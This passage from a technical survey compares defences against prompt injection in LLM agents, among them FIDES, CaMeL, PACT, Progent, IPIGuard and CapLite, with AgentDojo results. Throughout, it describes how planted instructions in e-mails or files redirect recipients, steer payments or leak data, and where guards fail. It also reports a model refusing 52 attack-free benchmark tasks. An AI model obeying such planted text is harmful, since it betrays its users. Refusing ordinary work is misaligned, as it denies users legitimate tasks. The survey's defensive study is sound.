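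The setup for AgentDojo combined the policies differently for different tools and checked only the integrity of the history, not of each argument. The agent could send an e-mail if either policy allowed it. The call to the stranger still fails under this looser rule, because neither policy allows it. A payment needed a trusted history, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both policies. The reader check also rejected any message containing an untrusted link, because links can leak data.

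### Keeping untrusted text out of the history

In the basic version, a history's label can only get worse. Once one e-mail from an outsider enters the history, every later call that needs a trusted history fails, even if the e-mail was harmless and the user has moved on to another task.

FIDES recovers some of these calls by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. When a tool result has a more restrictive label than the history, the system stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the model might see an e-mail's date next to placeholders for the subject and the body. The model can use a variable's name as an argument in a later call, and the system substitutes the text after the model has finished. For example, the planning model can forward a user's last three e-mails to a colleague without reading any of them.

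Summarising the e-mails is harder, because a language model has to read them. FIDES gives this job to a quarantined model, which can read untrusted text but cannot call tools. The idea comes from Simon Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" design. The planning model sends the quarantined model a question and the names of some variables, and the system stores the answer in a new variable. The answer gets the joined label of the history and of every variable the quarantined model read, so a summary of an untrusted e-mail is also untrusted.

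These additions let the agent complete the Project X errand. The planning model fetches the e-mails, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the manager the variable that holds the summary. The history stays trusted, so the AgentDojo e-mail rule allows the call even though the manager is not permitted to read the outsider's e-mail. The planning model never reads the planted instruction. An injection can still hijack the quarantined model, but it can only spoil the answer, for instance by making the summary empty.

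Some tasks require the planning model to know what a text says. For example, a user may ask the agent to create a calendar event only if someone has requested a meeting. To check, the agent can open the variable, which makes the history untrusted, or ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, which gives the outsider much less influence.

*SPA* handles such conditions in the label arithmetic. Its label for a step *s* that uses the variables *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is

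λ(*s*) = *pc* ⊔ λ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*x*ₙ),

where *pc* is the label of the conditions that led the plan to this step. If an outsider's e-mail decides whether a branch runs, every step in that branch is untrusted, even if all its arguments came from the user. *SPA* also checks labels before it displays anything to the user, whereas FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless.

### FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025

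Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. In the attack tests, which used GPT-4o, injections succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and 0 times with the checks on.

AgentDojo's scoring code counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues reported zero because they inspected the runs and discounted these and similar cases. In some, the policy had blocked the call that the code counted. In others, the agent had done something the policy permits, such as creating a calendar event with no participants, or had repeated a planted hotel recommendation, which FIDES does not try to prevent. The labels also favoured the defence, because Costa and colleagues had a list of the attacks when they assigned them, which a company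 labelling its own data would not have. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack in the benchmark could start from a field with a trusted label.

The table shows utility without an attack, as a percentage of tasks averaged over five runs.

| Model | Set-up | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
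| GPT-4o | Labels and policies only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1 | No protection | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1 | Labels and policies only | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1 | FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four suites, labels and policies alone cut GPT-4o's utility from 84% to 42%, and hiding untrusted text brought it back to 50%. With o1, the figures were 84%, 44% and 61%. o1, the stronger model, gained more because it handled variables better, whereas GPT-4o sometimes confused their names or opened data it did not need. In the Travel suite, many tools may run with an untrusted history as long as no data leaks, so hiding text had little benefit and mostly gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

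A better model cannot remove all of the loss. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks by hand and found that in about 43% of Banking and Slack tasks, the right sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads. Several Banking tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the policy should stop if an outsider could have written the file.

In FIDES, the planning model is not given the policies, so it may attempt a blocked action that it could have avoided. The later paper *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes PRUDENTIA, an agent that gets each tool's policy from the tool's description and tracks its own label. It can then plan around a restriction, or ask the user to endorse untrusted data (accept it as trusted) before opening it. Its planning also reflects that once it has opened one variable without endorsement, hiding the others brings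 no further benefit. The enforcement code is unchanged, so a planning mistake can reduce utility but not security.

FIDES has moved from a paper into a product. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release as part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation describes it as experimental and adds a confidentiality label for data tied to a user's identity.

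### Why each argument needs its own check

Variables allow the arguments of one call to have different labels. In the Project X errand, the recipient is trusted and the body is untrusted. The strict consequential-action policy requires every argument to be trusted, so it would block the summary even when the planning model has read nothing untrusted. The AgentDojo version ignored the integrity labels of arguments, so it would allow the summary, but also a payment whose account number the quarantined model had copied from a stranger's bill. Costa and colleagues recorded no successful attack in Banking with FIDES's checks on.

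They also describe a rule between these extremes. For a messaging tool, the choice of tool and the recipient must be trusted, while the message may contain untrusted text. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, prove that a guardrail needs some distinction of this kind. Their argument compares two calls to the same function, send_message(recipient, body):

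| Call | Source of the recipient | Source of the body | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | User | Web page | Allow |
| Redirected | Web page | Web page | Block |

Suppose a guardrail checks only whether a call contains untrusted data. It gives the same verdict to a legitimate message that contains untrusted data and to a message that an attacker has used untrusted data to redirect. Blocking both stops the legitimate message, while allowing both lets the attacker redirect the other. Adjusting the threshold does not help, because the guardrail has no information that distinguishes the two calls. A guardrail that checks the recipient separately allows the first and blocks the second.

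The proof applies only to guardrails that evaluate a call as a whole. Fan and colleagues put FIDES in this group. That classification ignores the argument-level rule that Costa and colleagues describe, although the AgentDojo policies did produce a single integrity verdict for each call.

PACT, Fan and colleagues' system, gives each tool a contract that assigns a role to every argument. Targets (such as recipients and file paths), commands and credentials are authority arguments and need high trust. Content, such as the body of a message, may come from anywhere. PACT also has roles for arguments that select an object or change a tool's behaviour, and it treats unclear cases strictly.

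Each value carries a set of origins *O* and a trust level τ, from "external" at the bottom through "tool output" and "user" to "trusted". When the agent combines values, PACT keeps every origin and the lowest trust level:

merge(⟨*O*₁, τ₁⟩, ⟨*O*₂, τ₂⟩) = ⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(τ₁, τ₂)⟩.

PACT allows an argument if its trust level reaches the minimum for its role and none of its origins is on the role's forbidden list. It also tracks outstanding obligations, such as a check that a trusted procedure still has to perform. The origins matter because a tool that reformats a web page may return a value with the level "tool output", which hides that the content came from outside, but the set of origins still includes the web page. When Fan and colleagues stopped PACT from carrying origins over from earlier steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks it blocked fell from 100% to 80%. Removing the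 roles cut utility from 100% to 40%.

In their main test of the principle, Fan and colleagues supplied the correct provenance by hand for 17 cases. The reported percentages correspond to nine legitimate calls and eight attacks. PACT judged all 17 correctly. A simplified version of FIDES blocked three legitimate calls and missed five attacks. A simplified version of CaMeL, a system that fixes its plan before it reads untrusted text, blocked six legitimate calls and missed no attacks. Because Fan and colleagues wrote both simplified versions and designed the cases around mixed-trust calls, the result is better evidence for argument-level checks than for how the original systems rank.

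On AgentDojo, PACT had to infer roles and provenance automatically. With Qwen-max, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini, it stopped every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks. The CaMeL version completed 28.9% to 30.9%, and agents with no defence completed 46.4% to 59.8%. With Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper reports PACT's security as 96.3% in its text but 100% in its table. The security percentages match a count over the benchmark's 27 injected goals, and by that count the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of them, so the security gain is small. PACT's lead over CaMeL in task completion is stronger evidence in its favour.

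PACT's automatic version also depends on guesses. It first looks for exact matches between an argument and earlier data, then applies rules of thumb, and leaves unclear cases to a language model. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right provenance 77.4%. In simulation, PACT and its backup policies still blocked 88% of attacks when half the roles were wrong at random, but security fell to 40% when every target argument had the role "content". A hostile tool developer might cause such systematic errors by choosing misleading argument names.

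Even perfect checks on a tool call's arguments do not check the decision to make the call. Suppose an outsider's e-mail persuades the agent to delete a folder that the user mentioned earlier. The folder's name came from the user, so the argument passes. Fan and colleagues state that PACT does not cover such attacks. The basic version of FIDES covers them because its label reflects everything the model had read when it chose the tool.

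*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) combines the two requirements in a system called CXI. CXI requires separate authority for each protected argument and for the call itself, including when it runs and how often the agent repeats it. It tracks what influenced a choice as well as where the chosen text came from. If a tool's name comes from a trusted list but an outsider's text led the agent to pick it, CXI treats the choice as untrusted. Trusted code can release a validated value for a single purpose. For example, a file path from an error log may fill the path argument of one call but cannot also be used to choose the tool or mark a change as approved. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, 231 tasks finished safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised argument, effect or call.

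### Following influence more closely

With conservative labels, once an agent reads one untrusted page, everything it then writes is labeled untrusted, and so is everything that another agent derives from that output. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. One remedy it suggests is a graded label that estimates how much information an output carries about each source.

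In November 2026, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reported on a simulation that varied the size of agent systems, how their parts connect and which tools each agent has. Some features of the layout correlated strongly with the loss of utility, at up to 0.96 in absolute value. A better layout reduced the loss but could not eliminate it, so the paper calls for mechanisms that deliberately lower labels.

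Another approach is to stop irrelevant data from affecting the label. In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a screener runs before the agent's model produces each output. It marks the parts of the history that matter for the next step, and the system joins only their labels. The system then blanks out everything in the history with a more restrictive label than the joined one, and the agent's model works from what remains.

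Suppose the assistant has read the outsider's e-mail, and the user then asks it to remind the manager of a meeting in the calendar. The screener selects the request and the calendar entry, which are both trusted. The system hides the outsider's e-mail, and the reminder goes out. Basic FIDES would have treated the reminder as untrusted.

The screener is a model that may make mistakes or fall for an injection. Zhong and colleagues argue that these failures cannot compromise security, because the label always matches what the agent's model is allowed to read. If the screener selects the outsider's e-mail unnecessarily, the call becomes untrusted and the user has to confirm it. If it leaves out an e-mail that the task needs, the agent lacks that information. An attacker who fools the screener can cause either problem but cannot use hidden text to steer a call that counts as trusted.

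One of the two screeners asks a language model which parts of the input matter. The other uses a small neural network to infer this from attention scores, which measure how strongly an output depends on each part of the input. The network was right only 81% of the time on test data, which would be a serious problem if security depended on its accuracy.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. One Workspace case fell outside the guarantee because a text labelled as the user's own contained a possible injection. Without an attack, utility fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Utility fell most on Slack, to 22% and 33% respectively, because its tasks often involve acting on content from an untrusted website. Every call that would have needed the user's confirmation was refused in these tests, so a user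 who approved legitimate calls would get more done. Screening also roughly doubled the time and cost of the Banking tasks.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines the log of a finished run and tries to trace which untrusted sources influenced each sensitive call. It first compares texts for exact or partial copies, then for similar meaning to catch paraphrases. If it finds no match, a language model judges whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained nothing relevant. This can reveal that a planted "policy" e-mail made an agent forward other messages to an outsider, even though the forwarded messages contain none of its text. NeuroTaint also saves labels with whatever the agent writes to memory, so it can follow data from one session to the next.

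Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own across 20 agent frameworks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model. In half the scenarios, untrusted data influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms, while a baseline modelled on FIDES missed 92 and raised 106. The baseline's false alarms are to be expected, because it counts everything the agent has read as an influence. Its misses are harder to explain, because conservative labels should catch every flow within a single session. Forty of the misses came from four frameworks on which the baseline never raised an alarm, so it may have been poorly adapted to those frameworks.

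NeuroTaint decides whether to report a flow directly from similarity thresholds and a model's judgement. By contrast, FIDES computes labels without asking a model what influenced what, and RTBAS hides any data that its screener leaves out of the label. In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, repeated paraphrasing or passing through memory had weakened the text's resemblance to its source, and an attacker could aim for the same effect. The judging model also reads the untrusted text, which exposes it to the kind of manipulation that Kanwat demonstrated on safety guards. NeuroTaint works after the run, so it cannot stop an action even when it correctly reports a flow, and a miss does not itself let an action through.

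## What is gained by planning before untrusted text is read?

FIDES hides untrusted text from its planning model, but the model still chooses each step after the previous one has finished, and it can open a hidden variable when it needs the text inside. A stricter design fixes the plan when the agent has read only the user's request, so the agent cannot add a step after it fetches an outsider's e-mail.

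### The dual-model pattern

In Willison's dual LLM design, from which FIDES took its quarantined model, a privileged model writes the plan and controls the tools but never reads untrusted text. Only the quarantined model reads that text. For the Project X errand, the plan has the same three steps as in FIDES, but the privileged model decides on all of them before the search runs.

An agent that plans before reading untrusted text has control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data cannot add steps to its plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as keeping every run inside a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may still determine which of the program's branches the agent takes (branch steering), but it cannot create a new branch.

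Control-flow integrity does not protect the values the plan uses. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), hidden text can only make an answer wrong, but the plan then uses that answer. In one of its examples, an injection makes the quarantined model quote the user's notes in a reply, and the plan sends the reply. The damage depends on what the plan does with the answer. In the Project X errand, a corrupted summary goes to the manager. If the plan took the recipient's address from an e-mail, the outsider could choose who received the summary.

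### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Debenedetti, one of AgentDojo's developers, introduced CaMeL with a different team in 2025. It combines the dual-model pattern with labels on individual values. The privileged model writes its plan as a Python program, which for Project X might look like this in simplified form:

```
emails  = search_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise the progress", emails)
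send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and which other values it depends on, and checks a security policy before every tool call. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of a policy that stops the agent from e-mailing private data to someone not allowed to read it. With this policy, CaMeL would face the same conflict as FIDES, because the summary draws on an outsider's e-mail that the manager may not read.

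A model that writes the whole program in advance also has to write code to process results it has not seen, whereas an ordinary agent works out each result's format when it arrives. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL could complete a reasonable number of tasks.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found flaws in CaMeL's tracking and measured how much of its protection comes from planning alone. They paired each of AgentDojo's 16 Banking tasks with each of its nine injected goals, for 144 pairs. In 97 of these, the attack needs a tool call or a file that a plan for the user's task would never include, so fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contains calls that could serve the attacker, for instance because the user and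 the attacker both want the agent to make a payment.

Garby and colleagues then ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, with and without its policies. Without the policies, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. Two belonged to the group of 97. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a program with a branch for every tool, so the plan, though fixed in advance, could carry out almost any instruction in the file.

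With the policies on, none of 588 completed attack runs succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 67% to 37.5% on GPT-5.2 and from 71% to 37.5% on MiMo-v2.5. In this test, planning first stopped nearly all the attacks. The policies stopped the last few, but also kept the agent from completing almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and an attacker who knew the plan could target the values it uses.

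### Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT: rules that a model writes

Three other systems also have the agent's model write something down before it acts, which ordinary code then enforces.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the model writes rules that list the permitted calls and set conditions on their arguments. Code blocks any call that no rule allows. In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The first rules permit only the search for that e-mail. After finding the e-mail, the model sees that the to-do list asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, so it proposes new rules for reading mail and posting messages. Once it has looked up the user's Slack name, it narrows the posting rule to that one recipient.

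These updates happen after the model has read untrusted text, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted instructions could use them to loosen the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that compares the old and new policies logically. An update that only removes permissions takes effect at once, while one that adds permissions needs approval. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and it fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would get few requests.

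*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plans further ahead by having the model draw up a graph of tool calls before it reads any tool result. An arrow from one call to another means the second needs the first one's result. The model marks arguments it cannot yet know as "unknown" and fills them in as the agent works through the graph. It may add calls along the way, but only ones that read data.

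When arguments are filled in from untrusted text, an attacker who wants the same tool as the user can still succeed by changing them. If the user asks the agent to pay for an order, the graph already contains a payment, and an injection only has to change the account. As a decoy, IPIGuard lets the model answer the injected instruction with an extra call, treats that call as if it had run, and then has the model fill in the real payment. With GPT-4o-mini and the strongest of four attacks, the decoy lowered the attack success rate from 4.8% to 0.6%, compared with 27.2% for an undefended agent. Without an attack, an agent with IPIGuard completed 67% of tasks, against 68% for the undefended one. Under attack, it used about twice as many tokens. The decoy works only if the model answers the injection with the extra call, so the protection of arguments depends on the model's behaviour rather than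 the graph.

DRIFT has the model write the expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their parameters. A validator checks each call against both, and another component tries to isolate injected instructions.

### CapLite: the model proposes and code authorises

Xu and colleagues designed CapLite so that no model-written rule decides what the agent may do. One small model plays several roles, but ordinary code makes every security decision. A run goes like this:

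1. Code derives a policy from the tools' names, documentation and parameter lists. The policy marks which tools write, meaning that they change something, and which of their arguments are authority arguments.
2. The model, as Planner, sees only the request and the tool documentation. It lists up to ten calls and either copies each argument from the request or leaves a placeholder. The write calls in this list are now committed, and no later step can add to them or reorder them.
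3. As Reader, the model makes up to ten further lookups, which it can adapt to what it finds. Code refuses any lookup whose destination the request does not state.
4. Code extracts up to 32 candidate values for each placeholder from the results. For an authority argument, it discards every candidate that does not appear in the request. The model, as Binder, picks one of the remaining candidates by its identifier, or answers "none" or "ask". It cannot type in a value of its own.
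5. As Composer, the model writes content arguments such as the body of an e-mail.
6. Code called the Mediator checks each committed write just before it runs. The first failure stops all the remaining writes.

The model then reports to the user. If *q* is the request and *G*(*q*) is the set of values it states, CapLite guarantees two things:

- The writes that run are the first *k* writes on the Planner's list, in the same order, for some *k*.
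- Every authority argument of those writes is in *G*(*q*), or the user has confirmed it.

*G*(*q*) contains the e-mail addresses, account numbers, web addresses, dates, numbers and quoted strings in the request, plus every phrase of up to eight tokens. Code requires an exact match except for capitals and spacing, so a request containing 100 does not authorise a payment of 1.

Suppose the user in the Project X case types the manager's address. The Planner commits one write, an e-mail to that address, and leaves the body open. The Reader then fetches the messages, including the outsider's. The planted instruction can lead the Reader to look up more mail, but the Reader cannot send anything. The Composer writes the summary, the Mediator finds the address in the user's request, and the e-mail goes out. The outsider may have corrupted the summary or caused it to include private mail, but only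 the manager receives it.

Now suppose the user writes "my manager" and gives no address. The Planner leaves a placeholder for the recipient, and the Reader may find the right address in the mailbox. Code discards that address because the request does not state it, and CapLite asks the user to confirm the recipient. An outsider cannot redirect the summary just by e-mailing a false "new address" for the manager, but the attack would succeed if the user confirmed that address without checking it.

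Xu and colleagues removed parts of CapLite one at a time and tested each version on eight models, with 7,432 attack runs per version. Without the Mediator and its filter on candidates, 106 attacks succeeded. When both were in place but the Planner could add writes after reading, 53 succeeded, because some injected goals use only values that the user has already mentioned. Early commitment is therefore still needed even with the exact match. No attacks succeeded when the Binder could write its own values, because the Mediator still checked them.

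### Five defences on 15 models

Xu and colleagues ran all five defences on their 15 open-weight models, using the same model for every role within a defence. They tested each defence in 929 attack runs per model, or 13,935 runs across the models. The table gives attack counts as totals and all other figures as averages over the models.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Tokens per run |
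|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 16.66% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 4.85% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 3.12% | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 1.54% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 0.14% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 0% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

The runs exclude one Travel goal, which requires only a sentence in the agent's final answer. CapLite does not defend against it because it involves no write.

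The systems failed in two ways, depending on what the model had written. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the model writes rules about what the agent may do, and a mistake in the rules can let an attack through. At least one attack succeeded on 14 models with Progent, 13 with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT. On the four models where no attack succeeded against DRIFT, the agent completed less than 10% of its tasks, so it was safe mainly because it did so little. On Llama-3.1-8B, 71 attacks succeeded with IPIGuard, compared with 33 against the undefended agent. Progent's policies also blocked between 25% and 77% of the write calls that agents attempted under attack, depending on the model.

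In CaMeL, the model writes the program that runs, and when it makes a mistake, usually nothing happens. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs never produced a working program. With Granite-4.2-8B the figure was 68%, because the model returned no code. CaMeL gives the model up to ten attempts to repair a program, which helps explain its high token count. Of the 20 attacks that succeeded, 17 were on LFM2.5-2.6B.

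The test conditions may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and limited most calls to 2,048 output tokens, and both restrictions probably make it harder to write a program than to choose a candidate. On the two Gemma models that wrote programs most reliably, CaMeL's task completion rate under attack was 12 and 14 percentage points higher than CapLite's, because a program can loop over records and branch on what they contain.

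### What small models leave unknown about frontier models

Two of the 15 models had 32 and 35 billion parameters, and the rest had at most 12 billion. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models in this range do not write more reliable rules. With Progent, more attacks succeeded on larger Qwen3 models, and the same rise appeared with IPIGuard and in the Gemma-4 family.

Much of that increase came from the agents themselves, which also became easier to hijack without a defence. On the smallest Qwen3 model, 28 attacks succeeded under Progent and 63 without a defence. On the largest, 132 succeeded under Progent and 278 without a defence. Progent cut successful attacks by a little more than half in both cases, so its policies were about equally effective. The newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did better, with 22 successful attacks under Progent and 211 without a defence.

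The trend towards easier hijacking does not extend to the leading commercial models. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran 949 attacks per model against teams with no defence. GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 36.1% of runs, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none. They caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect how weak the benchmark's attacks are more than how well the model would resist stronger ones.

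The same study suggests that frontier models also write better programs. Each agent ran CaMeL without security policies, so the utility loss comes from the planning method, not from blocked calls. AssetOpsBench, the second benchmark in the table, consists of industrial maintenance tasks. The figures are the percentages of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Model | AgentDojo tasks, no defence | AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, no defence | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL |
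|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 87.5 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 75.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 64.3 | 20.5 |

Fable 5's AgentDojo figures cover only the 45 tasks it did not refuse. It refused the other 52 even though they contained no attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. CaMeL reduced the number of AgentDojo tasks GPT-4.1 completed by half, but reduced GPT-5.5's by only about a sixth. The few attacks that still succeeded under CaMeL all passed through a message from one agent to another.

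None of these studies tested Progent, IPIGuard, DRIFT or CapLite on a model of that level. The results with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini suggest that larger commercial models write better rules than most of the 15 models in Xu and colleagues' study, but the systems' own developers ran those tests, and they used older models.

It is also uncertain how well CapLite would work on a frontier model. Poor planning caused 43% of its failures without an attack, and in most of those cases the Planner had committed no write. A stronger model should make fewer such mistakes, but the gap between CapLite and the undefended agent was far larger on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B than on the weakest model. Without an attack, the undefended agent completed 91% of tasks on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and CapLite completed 42%, compared with 18% and 11% on the weakest model. Some of the loss seems to come from limits on what a CapLite plan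 can express.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues give a precise account of which tasks an agent can plan in advance. Let *D* be the set of states the user's data might be in, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is in state *d*. A task is data-independent if

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *d* in *D*.

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data contains. The Project X task qualifies because the agent searches, summarises and sends in the same order for any set of e-mails. If no single sequence works in every case, the task is data-dependent. An example is creating a calendar event only if someone has asked for a meeting, since the agent should create one event for some mailboxes and none for others.

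Costa and colleagues also divided AgentDojo's data-independent tasks into those that need a quarantined model to interpret text and those that only pass data along.

| Share of tasks (%) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, no text to interpret | 47.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Data-independent, with a quarantined model | 47.5 | 90.0 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| Data-dependent | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

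The suite sizes imply that 20 of the 97 tasks are data-dependent. An agent can still plan some of these in advance if the plan can contain conditions. For example, one Banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. A CaMeL program can read the transactions and put the change inside an "if". CapLite's list of writes has no conditions. In a recorded run on Qwen3-8B, CapLite committed to the password change before reading any transactions, and it would apparently have made the change even if none were suspicious.

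A condition gives the outsider some influence, which a planner can limit. The yes-or-no answer that FIDES can request for the calendar task carries at most one bit of untrusted information to the planning model. If the quarantined model instead chooses from *n* fixed options, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the e-mail, the limit is log₂ *n* bits, or about 1.6 bits for three options. The outsider cannot fit a new instruction into so few bits but can still cause the wrong option to be chosen. The planner also needs the event's details, which the quarantined model copies from the e-mail. If they include the guest list, the outsider decides who is invited unless another rule checks the names.

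An agent often cannot tell which tool calls it needs until it has seen the results of earlier ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this, because a tool's result showed that another call was necessary and the program did not contain it. IPIGuard and CapLite therefore allow extra lookups, but they differ in how safe they assume lookups are. In IPIGuard, An and colleagues treat read-only calls as harmless even when an injection causes them, and they count visits to an attacker's website as having no real-world impact. But such visits can leak private data, and in Xu and colleagues' test, planted text made agents contact an attacker's address in 69 of 168 runs with IPIGuard. CapLite prevents this by checking destinations.

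*ActGuard* (2026) replaces the complete plan with a prediction at each step. The agent predicts which tools it might plausibly use next, without their arguments, and an auditor compares the next call with that prediction. The auditor treats a call outside the prediction as a warning sign but does not automatically block it. This lets the agent adapt to what it finds, but because it makes each prediction after reading earlier results, an injection could affect the prediction as well as the call.

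Some requests, such as "read my to-do list and pay the bills on it", let outside text determine the whole plan. An and colleagues argue that users should not give such instructions, because once the user tells the agent to act on outside content, a planted instruction looks like part of the task. Progent can carry out such a request if someone approves each new permission. That person then has to judge whether the list really comes from the user, which the planner could not determine either.

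## What does the record of earlier actions add?

A plan made in advance cannot contain a value that the agent learns only by reading the data. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. Nobody knows the recipient or the amount until the agent has read the transactions, so a rule based only on the current call must either allow payments to anyone or forbid the refund. A rule that depends on history can be tighter, allowing a payment only after the agent has fetched the transactions, and only to a sender and for an amount that appear in them.

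In Sapien, a model writes such rules from the user's request and the tool documentation, before the agent reads anything untrusted. Tiffany and colleagues tested whether each policy would let an attack through if the attacker fully controlled the agent. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 62% to 85%, about twice as many as a plain list of allowed tools did. Agents restricted by the policies completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted agents.

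### One rule traced over four calls

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write history-dependent rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. In this notation, "after reading a confidential file, send nothing outside" becomes

G(*read_confidential* → G ¬*send_outside*),

where G means "from this point on, always". The rule corresponds to a machine with two states. It starts as "open", and reading a confidential file makes it "restricted". No call changes it back, and the guardrail blocks outside messages while it is restricted.

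| Call | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. E-mail a meeting time to a client | Open | Allow | Open |
| 2. Read the salary file | Open | Allow | Restricted |
| 3. E-mail the manager, a colleague | Restricted | Allow | Restricted |
| 4. E-mail the same meeting time to the client | Restricted | Block | Restricted |

Calls 1 and 4 are identical, so a check on the call alone would treat them the same way. The rule blocks call 4 even though a meeting time reveals nothing about salaries.

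Xiao and colleagues tested their system, ContrAgent, on written procedures for seven kinds of customer service, such as banking and healthcare. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the share of forbidden tasks that the agent correctly left undone from 32% to 98%, while the share of permitted tasks completed fell only from 91% to 90%. They had built the rules from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring, so the result shows that enforcement works when somebody has already written down the right rules.

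### APPA: labels for data and a log for events

FIDES's labels summarise some history, because they reflect everything the model has read. But they cannot record that a manager approved a payment or that a message has already gone out. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps two records. One is the session's current label, which works much as it does in basic FIDES. The other is a log of effects. The system adds an entry to the log whenever a tool reports success, and entries are never removed.

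If *E* is the set of effects in the log, a tool's policy can use two conditions:

- prior(*k*) holds if *k* ∈ *E*, as in "pay only after an approval".
- no_prior(*k*) holds if *k* ∉ *E*, as in "send the release code only once".

APPA checks each call twice. Before the call runs, it works out what the session's label would be afterwards and tests that label against the policy. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. For example, one of the test tools reads a confidential ledger and e-mails it out of the company, and a check against the session's existing label would have found nothing confidential. After the call, APPA checks what the tool returned before the model sees it.

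Many real tools come without labels. APPA marks their results "unknown" and lets the agent work with them until a call depends on the missing label. A registered procedure called a cast must then assign that label, up to a ceiling fixed in advance. If no cast applies, APPA blocks the call.

A block comes with a list of ways to clear it. Reading more data never helps, because reading cannot loosen the label, but four other routes may be available:

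- The agent completes a missing prerequisite, such as logging a clearance.
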